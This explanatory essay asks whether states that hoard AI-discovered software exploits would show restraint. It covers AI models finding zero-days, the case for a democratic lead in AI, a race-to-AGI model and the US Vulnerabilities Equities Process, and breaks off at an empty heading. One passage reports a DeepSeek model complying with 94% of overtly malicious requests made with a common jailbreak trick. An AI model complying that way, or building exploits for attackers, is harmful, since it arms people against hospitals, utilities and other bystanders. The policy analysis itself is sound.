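# Would states that hoard AI-discovered exploits show restraint?

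## What are hoarded exploits, and what would restraint mean?

In computer security, hoarding means that a government keeps a software flaw secret for its own use instead of telling the maker. Intelligence agencies and armed forces in several countries, including the United States, China and Russia, collect such flaws to use for hacking. But a flaw that lets a state into a foreign ministry's computers is usually also in the computers of its own hospitals and banks, so keeping it secret leaves them exposed. For a long time, only a few specialists could find flaws of this quality. Since 2026, AI models have found thousands of them. Some AI companies and officials therefore argue that democracies should win the race for the strongest AI, because they are less likely to misuse what it finds. This claim can be checked against governments' past behavior.

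### From discovery to disclosure or retention

Suppose a front-door lock that opens from a phone has a programming mistake that makes it accept one particular wrong passcode. The mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is something in software or hardware that lets a person do what its makers did not intend. If someone notices it and writes a small program that opens any such lock, that program is an exploit, meaning working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to break in or cause damage. While the manufacturer doesn't know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it. During that time, installing every update does not protect a home against it. When the manufacturer finds out, it writes a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, but the patch protects only the homes that install it.

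Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that finding a flaw and building an exploit are different skills, and that an attacker needs both. Many flaws never become exploits. Some only crash a program, and others need conditions that rarely arise.

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it, sell it or keep it secret. In the usual form of disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker confirms the problem and writes a patch, and the details are published afterwards, so that users have a patch to install by the time attackers read about the flaw. The AI company Anthropic gives makers at most 90 days plus a further 45 before it publishes. But a published patch also shows attackers where to look. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, puts the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at 20 hours as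 of April 2026, while many systems go without the patch for months or years.

An agency that keeps a flaw secret instead of disclosing it has its engineers build an exploit, test it and store it until someone wants to use it. The exploit works until the maker learns of the flaw, which can happen when an independent researcher finds it, a victim catches an attack and analyzes it, or someone steals or leaks the agency's files. Until then, everyone who uses the product, including the agency's own citizens, is exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The agency can still disclose the flaw after two years of use, but it cannot take a disclosure back. Some governments have a formal procedure, known as an equities process, for deciding whether to keep or disclose a flaw.

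### What governments want them for

Most attackers don't need zero-days, because known flaws work against the many organisations that are behind on their updates. Zero-days matter against organisations that are up to date, and IAPS notes that states have long had the resources to find or buy them for use on well-defended, high-value targets, such as a weapons laboratory or a foreign minister's phone. Brokers serve this demand, and the rarest exploits sell for millions of dollars. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in volunteer-maintained software will often earn far more from a broker than from the volunteers. Agencies also keep some exploits to test their own defences.

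Whether a state shows restraint depends more on what it does inside a system than on how it got in. Cyber espionage means breaking into a system to copy information without damaging it. A disruptive operation stops, damages or destroys systems or data. In pre-positioning, the intruder gains hidden access now so that it can disrupt the system later, and takes only what it needs to get back in.

One exploit can serve all three purposes, so outsiders have trouble judging what an intruder intends. A company that discovers a quiet intruder in its network can rarely tell a spy from a saboteur waiting for orders, and has to guess from where the intruder went. Someone who spent months in the control systems of a water utility, which hold few secrets worth copying, was probably not there to spy.

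### What AI changed

According to IAPS, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and through most of 2025 models found them in ones and tens. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

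*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers put a copy of the software under test on an isolated machine and essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000. The runs turned up several dozen findings in addition to a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash, over a network, any machine running the system.

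The gain in building exploits was larger still. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. Nobody had trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that any developer whose model becomes good enough at programming will also have one that can build exploits.

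The estimate of thousands of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. By April, professional reviewers had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The estimate assumes they would agree as often on the rest. Outside testing supports the broader picture. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found that the model improved on earlier ones, above all in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a mock company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though no staff were defending the network.

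Anthropic decided against general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before others had comparable tools. At the time of the April announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. For some months, then, a private company held a stock of zero-days that many intelligence services might have wanted, though it differed from a hoard because Anthropic meant to get the flaws fixed.

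In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted at the time that containment would probably fail because leading developers tend to match one another within months. He has so far been more right than wrong. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview beat in April, and no deliberately planted way in.

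China is not far behind. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, for two weeks of safety work. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 about half a year behind the best closed models.

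Access to the strongest American versions is restricted. Anthropic sells its current model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block risky work, and offers the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI vets its customers similarly. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that governments as well as companies had access to Mythos Preview by June. Governments can also cut off access. A US export-control order made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, until officials approved its return to a set of American organisations.

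### Four parts of restraint

In April, Anthropic wrote that the new capabilities gave the United States and its allies one more reason to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. That argument holds only if the leading countries would hold back where their rivals would not. A government can hold back in four largely independent ways.

The first is disclosure, meaning whether the state tells the makers of the affected products about the flaws it finds, and how soon. The percentage of flaws disclosed is a poor measure of restraint. An agency could report a hundred minor flaws, keep the three that give access to most of the world's phones, and lose almost none of its ability to hack.

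Custody means guarding the flaws and exploits the state keeps, so that no thief, careless contractor or disloyal employee passes them on. A well-intentioned government can still fail at this.

Choice of targets concerns whom the state hacks. Hacking an enemy's military command is different from hacking a journalist, a dissident or a city's water supply. Pre-positioning is mostly a matter of target choice, because it does no damage until somebody gives the order. A state that hides in a hospital network has already chosen a civilian target, even if it never gives that order.

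Limits on damage cover harm to both the target and bystanders. They concern whether the operation copies data or destroys it, whether the victim can recover, and whether the tool stops where its makers intended. The obvious danger is code that spreads from machine to machine on its own.

Suppose a small democracy's intelligence service finds forty flaws in the software that runs office telephones. It reports thirty-eight and uses the other two to listen to calls at a hostile neighbour's army headquarters, without damaging anything. Then a contractor takes the exploits home on a laptop, thieves copy them, and a criminal gang uses them to shut down hospital switchboards in a dozen countries. The service did well on disclosure, choice of targets and limiting damage in its own operations, but its failure to keep the exploits secure hurt more people than anything it did on purpose. The neighbour,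 meanwhile, reports none of the flaws it finds, guards them perfectly, and uses one to cut off a city's telephones for an evening. Most people would say the first country showed more restraint, though staff at the affected hospitals might disagree.

AI complicates the first two parts in particular. IAPS points out that a state with enough computing power could train and run specialised systems to find flaws on demand in a particular target's software, and so would have less need of a stockpile. Such a state might hold no secret flaws when inspected and a dozen within a week, so the size of its stockpile would be little evidence of its restraint. Its restraint would depend on whether it used its models to search common software and reported the flaws before it needed them. Custody would have to cover the model too, including who may run it with the safeguards off.

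### Evidence about secret programmes

Outsiders cannot inspect these programmes. Governments publish some of their rules and occasionally a few figures, but they normally don't disclose how many flaws they have kept, which readers would need to interpret those figures. Most other information comes from leaks, criminal indictments and security companies' reports, each of which is biased in a different way.

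A leak can be very detailed because it consists of an agency's own files. But it shows only one agency at one moment, and only an agency that failed to protect its files, so leaks are better evidence on custody than on anything else. Indictments name people, dates and victims, and prosecutors have to be ready to prove those details. But prosecutors charge foreign hackers and criminals, and hardly ever their own government's hackers for following orders. Security companies see attacks on their customers' machines. Google's analysts, for example, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, but such counts miss exploits that are stored unused or that work without anyone noticing. Many of these companies also sell to governments, and may be slower to publish on a friendly state's operation than on a hostile one's.

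Restraint is harder to observe than its absence, because the public rarely learns of an operation that a minister refused to approve but can see the damage when one goes wrong and breaks thousands of computers. The public record therefore makes all governments look somewhat more destructive than they are. It may well also understate their espionage, which succeeds when nobody finds out. More of a state's misdeeds become public if it has a free press, courts that hear complaints against the security services, and employees who leak, so finding few recorded misdeeds by an autocracy is weak evidence that it behaved well.

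Outsiders can sometimes check a holder's honesty. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints for many of the flaws it could not yet describe. Each is a short code that anyone can match against the full report, once it appears, to confirm that the company had the flaw in April. This works only if the report is eventually published. If an intelligence service that never meant to disclose its flaws published such codes, outsiders would learn nothing from them except perhaps how many flaws it held.

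## Why might winning the AI race make offensive misuse less likely?

The fullest version of the argument is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, five weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States and its allies lead China by 12 to 24 months because policymakers stopped chip smuggling and made it harder for Chinese companies to train their models on the outputs of American ones. In the other, policymakers did neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

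If a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the company argues, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds flaws and links them into attacks on its own, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Instead, an American company built the model and gave it to defenders. Firefox's developers used it to help fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An intelligence service that wanted to break into computers would have kept a similar list of bugs secret. It could also have used them quickly, since Anthropic expects that once a model learns to find flaws, the government that controls it will field the skill "in weeks, not years".

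Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in several essays that democracies should stay ahead in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he argues that only a comparably powerful AI can defend against a powerful AI. Each generation of models also helps to build the next, so a country that is ahead may become very hard to catch, and he wants to ensure that an authoritarian country doesn't get that lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II US Marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and defends its members against AI attacks. By September he was worried enough about safety to propose, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies slow the improvement of their models while keeping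 the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, two months later, he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The US government also wants a lead. In September 2025, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference, "We will create an enduring advantage over China", according to The National (2025). A year later, Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, reported that President Trump and his officials were citing fear of Chinese dominance to argue for fewer AI rules. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks a comfortable lead would make rules easier to adopt.

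### Six premises and two conclusions

The argument depends on six premises, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

1. The leading country's government gets AI exploit finders before other governments do.
2. Defenders get early access too, and patch their systems before attackers have comparable tools.
3. A large lead deters rivals from attacking.
4. A large lead eases the pressure on developers and governments to cut corners on safety.
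5. Democratic institutions restrain what a democratic government does with its exploits.
6. An autocracy in front would use the same capability more.

People often confuse two conclusions that they draw from these premises. The first is that offensive misuse is less likely if democracies lead than if China does. The second is that a democracy in the lead will show restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocracy in the lead would sabotage foreign power grids and hospitals twenty times in a decade, and a democracy in the lead would do so five times. The first conclusion would be true, since the democracy's lead would mean fifteen fewer attacks. The second would be false, since the democracy would still carry out five.

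Establishing only the comparative conclusion gives a reason to want democracies ahead, but no reason to relax oversight of agencies that hold exploits. The comparative conclusion can hold even if democratic institutions are weak, as long as the autocracy's are weaker. The absolute conclusion requires democratic institutions to work even when the government is so far ahead that nobody can punish it. A lead that deters rivals from attacking also makes it harder for them to deter the leader.

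Much also depends on what counts as misuse, because the people who want the lead expect the leader to hack. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, recommended keeping "as large of a lead as possible" and listed military cyber operations among the uses that frontier models will support. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The case for winning therefore has to be that a democracy would choose its targets better and do less damage to bystanders, not that there would be less hacking.

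### Who gets the tools, and how soon

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper, published about two weeks earlier, including one about speed. His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, while people at the time might have been looking at the weapons. Ding adds that Anthropic took its figure of "weeks" from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that there is a lot of evidence of hype about AI in drones.

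Anthropic's defenders have a good answer on hacking. An exploit is software, so a state can use it without first building factories or retraining an army. The hacking units already have targets and trained staff, and Mythos Preview could build a working exploit overnight. Ding also concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, and Amodei wrote in September that it had begun to do so.

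Slow adoption is a bigger problem for the premise about patching. The argument relies on hospitals, water utilities and town councils to install the patches, and they tend to be late with any new technology. If Ding is right about how organisations change, a few well-funded attackers will benefit from AI well before most defenders do.

Ding next criticizes the thought experiment about a Chinese Mythos, though he grants it "some validity". China's 2021 regulations on reporting security flaws (RMSV) might oblige an AI laboratory to tell the state about the flaws its model finds. But according to a study that Ding quotes, the regulations don't make clear who counts as a provider of network products or how serious a flaw must be before anyone has to report it. The ministry in charge may also be unable to handle the volume of reports. Defenders of the paper can reply that a ruling party with power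 over a company does not need a well-drafted rule. Vagueness may even help the party, since a company unsure of its duties has a reason to report too much.

I find a different weakness more serious.

In the thought experiment, an American company shared its list of flaws with defenders, whereas a Chinese state would have kept the list for its hackers. This compares a company with a state, so it doesn't show what an American intelligence agency would have done with the same list.

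A rival can also close the gap by stealing the leader's models. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, but that this was changing because the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public added to the motive, since nobody in China could try it. A larger lead therefore gives rivals more reason to steal the models, and it lasts only as long as the leading country protects them.

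### Time to patch, and deterrence

Cairncross said in September that governments were "buying time" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). That time helps only if people use it for repairs. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the effort to keep strong models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from weak infrastructure.

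With Chinese models only about half a year behind, attackers will often have comparable tools before the slowest users have updated. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give many more of those users time to update, which supports Anthropic's case if policymakers can secure such a lead. They may be able to, since Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and expects it to turn increasingly into speed as AI improves. Ding gives the patching premise some unintended support. He doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and notes that many systems at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, turned out to be fairly well hardened when Mythos Preview went through them.

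The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Anthropic writes that in its favoured future the "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression". Yet Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude in *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report of September 2026, that the United States lacks both the defences and the credible deterrent to combat Chinese hacking. The United States was ahead in AI at the time. Anthropic could fairly answer that a lead of a few months is not overwhelming, but then nobody has yet seen the deterrent work.

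A lead in AI could deter a rival in two ways. Better defences might make the rival's attacks fail, which harms nobody outside the country. Or the rival might fear retaliation, but for that the leader must be able to disrupt the rival's systems at short notice, which usually means hiding in them beforehand. A government that deters by threat therefore does some of the pre-positioning that a restrained one would avoid.

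### Does a large lead make developers more careful?

Anthropic argues that when rivals are evenly matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone strip out the safeguards.

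Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). *Racing to the Precipice* presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

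Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the gap to 0.8 reduces that chance to 20%.

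On this point the model supports Anthropic's view. The sentence that Ding quotes from it doesn't show otherwise, because it is about adding teams when each knows only its own capability, not about the size of the leader's advantage. In that situation only weak teams take risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, which makes risk-taking matter a lot, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. With a *μ* of 6, where capability matters far more, the same change lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is hardly ever weak.

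The formula does support Ding's case in another way. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the gap, so a policy that doubles both leaves the leader no safer. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation with China on safety that Anthropic says it wants. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the game-theoretic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who value coming first enough will race however large the shared catastrophe might be. The more decisive Amodei makes a lead sound, the more reason China has to keep racing.

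Armstrong and colleagues also define safety narrowly, as a developer's precautions against its own AI going wrong. Their model leaves out what the winner does with a working AI, so a government could score a perfect 1 on safety and still hack hospitals. The model is relevant to whether developers cut corners, but not to any of the premises about restraint.

Recent American politics tests the premise more directly, and so far the evidence seems to count against it. The United States leads by some months, yet its officials still invoke China when they argue against regulation. A lead of two years might calm them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even that would not be enough, because making very powerful AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has. He concludes that the United States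 probably needs an agreement with China.

### More than two futures

Ding compares the choice between Anthropic's two scenarios to a religious fanatic's choice between good and evil. He argues that American and Chinese AI are more entangled than that. For example, the American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a Chinese model. He also thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression taking hold around the world. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the paper presents the scenarios as hypothetical illustrations and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line.

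The comparative conclusion covers only two worlds, and for exploits the more interesting futures are the ones it leaves out. The United States might be two years ahead and keep the best flaws for itself. Or the United States and China might be level, and both might report most of what they find because each knows that the other will soon find it too. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and one possibility is that it would use its existing exploits sooner, before they lost their value. Even if the comparative conclusion is true of its two worlds, a government cannot use it to choose among the others.

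### Amodei's limits on democracies

Amodei also worries about democracies holding this power. In January he ranked the actors that concern him by severity, and put democracies with strong AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens. But those safeguards depend partly on abuses needing many people's cooperation, and AI tools need very few people. He adds that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would therefore arm democracies "carefully and within limits", and compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

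He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban mass surveillance of a country's own people, and mass propaganda, entirely. In June he added that neither governments nor companies could safely be given full control of AI, and that members of his coalition would have to adopt safeguards against repression.

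These limits mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate when democracies use them against autocracies. His rule, which asks whether a practice would make a democracy more like its adversaries, is also hard to apply to hoarding, because democracies and autocracies both already keep flaws secret, spy, and prepare to disrupt their enemies' systems. Amodei, the strongest advocate of a democratic lead, has thus argued that democracies are less likely than autocracies to misuse AI, but has explicitly warned against assuming that they won't. He leaves open how a democracy should treat other countries' hospitals and power grids.

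### What the record should show

Governments hoarded exploits for decades before AI could find them, and each premise has consequences that anyone can look for in that history.

| Premise | If it is right, the record should show | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's government gets the tools first | Agencies in the most advanced countries had important exploits well before their rivals | Rivals caught up quickly by theft, purchase or their own research |
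| Early access buys time to patch | Agencies reported serious flaws early, and users installed the patches before attackers struck | Agencies kept the most useful flaws, or users patched too late |
| A lead deters attacks | Weaker states avoided attacking the strongest one | Weaker states attacked it anyway |
| A lead eases the pressure to cut corners | Governments that were ahead took more care over storing and testing their exploits | They were as careless when ahead as when level |
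| Democratic institutions restrain use | Courts, legislatures or officials stopped or narrowed operations before they did harm | Limits came only after a leak, or protected only the country's own citizens |
| An autocracy would use the capability more | Autocracies hit more civilian targets and did more damage than democracies of similar skill | The difference disappears between states of similar skill and in similar conflicts |

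The last row needs the most care because the most capable hackers have not always been on the same side as the most reckless ones, and a weak state at war may do more damage than a strong one at peace, whatever their systems of government. The record supports the comparative conclusion only if it shows that democracies and autocracies with similar means and similar reasons to attack behaved differently. For the absolute conclusion, the most important cases are those in which a democracy was far ahead and its target could not hit back, because the democracy's own institutions were then the main thing that could have stopped it.

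## How do the United States and its allies decide which flaws to keep secret?

Until 2010, an American agency that found a flaw could keep it secret without asking any other agency. At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects government networks, the director made this decision. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016), a Columbia University study that drew on interviews with officials, explains that keeping flaws in Soviet communications equipment secret exposed nobody in America, because the Soviet Union used its own products. The internet changed this, because both sides came to use the same products.

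### From a secret policy to a public charter

In 2008 President George W. Bush ordered a joint plan for the government's hacking and defence, which was to include a "Vulnerabilities Equities Process", or VEP. An equity is an agency's stake in a flaw, whether it wants to use the flaw or needs it fixed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American spy agencies, led the drafting of the policy, which was ready in 2010.

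For several years, agencies mostly ignored the review process. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the NSA kept reviewing the flaws it found on its own, and its decisions never reached the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of the agency's files. A review group that President Obama appointed afterwards recommended that the government get zero-days patched quickly, and use them only rarely, briefly and with the approval of senior officials from several departments. Obama accepted the recommendation in January 2014, but the new rules stayed classified.

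The public learned about the US government's process for these decisions because of Heartbleed, a flaw in software that websites use to encrypt their traffic. After researchers revealed it in April 2014, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years. The government denied this and, to make its denial credible, disclosed the process, which it said favoured telling software makers about flaws. Later that month Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published the questions he asked when an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret.

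Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, listed nine questions for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Four concern the danger of leaving it unpatched: how widely the core of the internet, the economy and national security systems use the product, how serious the risk is, how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it. Two concern the value of keeping it secret: how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. The other three are whether an agency could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it, how likely someone else is to find it, and whether anyone could patch it. He did not say how much weight each question should carry and wrote that there were no hard and fast rules, so two officials could give the same answers and still disagree about what to do.

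The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the policy and obtained a redacted copy. The U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015) put the NSA's defensive branch in charge of the secretariat and had senior officials from the participating agencies vote when they could not agree. An agency that lost could appeal, but the censors blacked out who would hear the appeal. Agencies did not have to submit flaws they had found before the policy took effect, although they were expected to volunteer any that posed especially significant risks.

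In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA exploits, some of which used previously unknown flaws in firewalls from two American companies, Cisco and Fortinet. Healey concluded that, by Daniel's questions, the NSA should have told both companies. But the NSA had these exploits by 2013, when it still decided alone whether to disclose flaws, and it may have found the flaws so early that they were never reviewed. Public pressure after the leaks led the White House to publish a new charter for the review process on 15 November 2017.

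The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) directs agencies to put the public's interest in cybersecurity first and disclose flaws unless they can show an overriding reason to use them. Rob Joyce, who then held Daniel's old job, argued that the government needed to keep some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

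So the US government moved little towards openness until an embarrassment forced it to. Snowden's leak came before the 2014 reform, an accusation in the press before Daniel's list, a lawsuit before the redacted policy, and the Shadow Brokers leaks before the charter. This counts somewhat against the premise that democratic institutions restrain hacking on their own. But courts, reporters and advocacy groups did extract rules from a very secretive part of government, which would be hard in a country without them.

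### One flaw's path through the process

Suppose an NSA team finds a flaw in a popular office router. If the flaw is new and not publicly known, the agency sends a description to the process's secretariat and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The NSA is still the secretariat, so in this case it reports to itself.

The secretariat notifies the other participants within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. If the Commerce Department objects because thousands of small firms own the router, it holds talks with the NSA within seven business days. If the talks fail, the participants put options before the Equities Review Board.

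The board meets monthly, or sooner when something is urgent. Its members come from ten departments and agencies: Defense (which includes the NSA and the military's Cyber Command), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), ODNI, Justice (which includes the FBI), Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, Energy, State, and the White House budget office. Healey counts the military, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement among those that use flaws, and Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security among those that mainly defend. On paper the board is fairly balanced, with four departments or agencies on each side and State and the budget office in between. Nobody outside knows how it votes, and an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate's intelligence committee, complained to Zetter that the public cannot tell how often the agencies that attack outvote those that defend.

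If the members cannot agree, they vote on a preliminary decision. The decision becomes final unless an agency with a stake contests it by notifying the secretariat.

When the board decides to disclose, the NSA should tell the router's maker within seven business days if possible, and check what the maker does about it. If the maker ignores the problem, the government can take other steps to protect users. Short of full disclosure, the board can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or let the maker know by "indirect means", which the charter does not define.

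If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider. The yearly review was an improvement, since Healey had found in 2016 that an agency could keep a flaw secret forever after a single decision.

An agency may also be able to use a flaw while other agencies are still discussing it. Healey's team proposed a presidential order forbidding agencies to use a flaw before the board approved it, which suggests that no such rule existed in 2016. The Japan Times (2015) reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them.

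### Flaws the board never reviews

In 2016 the FBI paid a six-figure sum for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI bought only the use of a tool and signed a non-disclosure agreement, so it never learned how the underlying flaw worked. Officials concluded they had nothing to review. Healey called this a loophole and urged the government to close it, because any agency could make the same arrangement, however important the flaw.

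The 2017 charter kept the exemption for flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. According to Zetter, these flaws don't go through review, and sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have, which are also the ones with the strongest case for telling the maker.

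Flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding are also exempt. Partners would have little reason to share their best discoveries with the United States if ten American departments could then vote to publish them. But the partner has at most judged the risk to its own country, and it has no duty to check which American hospitals use the product.

Each agency must still report the flaws it excludes under these exemptions to the board's chair, and the board's members learn how many each agency has excluded. Congress receives a classified count by category. The public receives none of this information, so it cannot tell whether the exemptions cover two flaws a year or two hundred.

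### Nobody but us

NSA officials have long argued that some flaws are safe to leave open because no other country could exploit them. They call these "nobody but us" flaws, or NOBUS. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that an attacker can exploit only with four acres of supercomputers. If only the NSA has that much computing power, he argued, it has no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed. Daniel's question about how likely others are to find a flaw is a milder version of the same test.

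An agency may be the only one able to use a flaw for several reasons. It may have the most computing power, as in Hayden's example, or the best position, since much of the world's internet traffic crosses the United States or its close allies. It may also be able to outspend others or employ more skilful people, but these are much weaker grounds for assuming that no one else can use the flaw. A broker who sells to the NSA can also sell to someone else, and another country's researchers may be good at their jobs too. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Healey, "we are not the smartest guys on the planet".

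It also matters whether a flaw is hard to find or hard to use. Hayden's encryption weakness would be hard to use even if the NSA published it. Other flaws are hard to find but may be easy to use once an exploit exists, and some of the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published reportedly took little skill to run. For such a flaw, "nobody but us" assumes both that no one else will find it and that the agency will never lose control of the exploit.

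Defenders of the NSA can point out that nobody publicly discovered the leaked firewall flaws in the three years between the date of the files and the leak. Two critics of the VEP, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, argue that it is pointless because there is no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese agencies use the same zero-days as American ones. On that view, disclosing a flaw deprives the United States of a source of intelligence without hurting its adversaries. Inglis answered that the process exists to check the NSA's power against other priorities, and Healey adds that fewer flaws are better even where the overlap is small. The size of the overlap depends on how often different groups find the same flaws, which AI models could change by making exceptional skill at finding flaws much more common.

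### The official numbers

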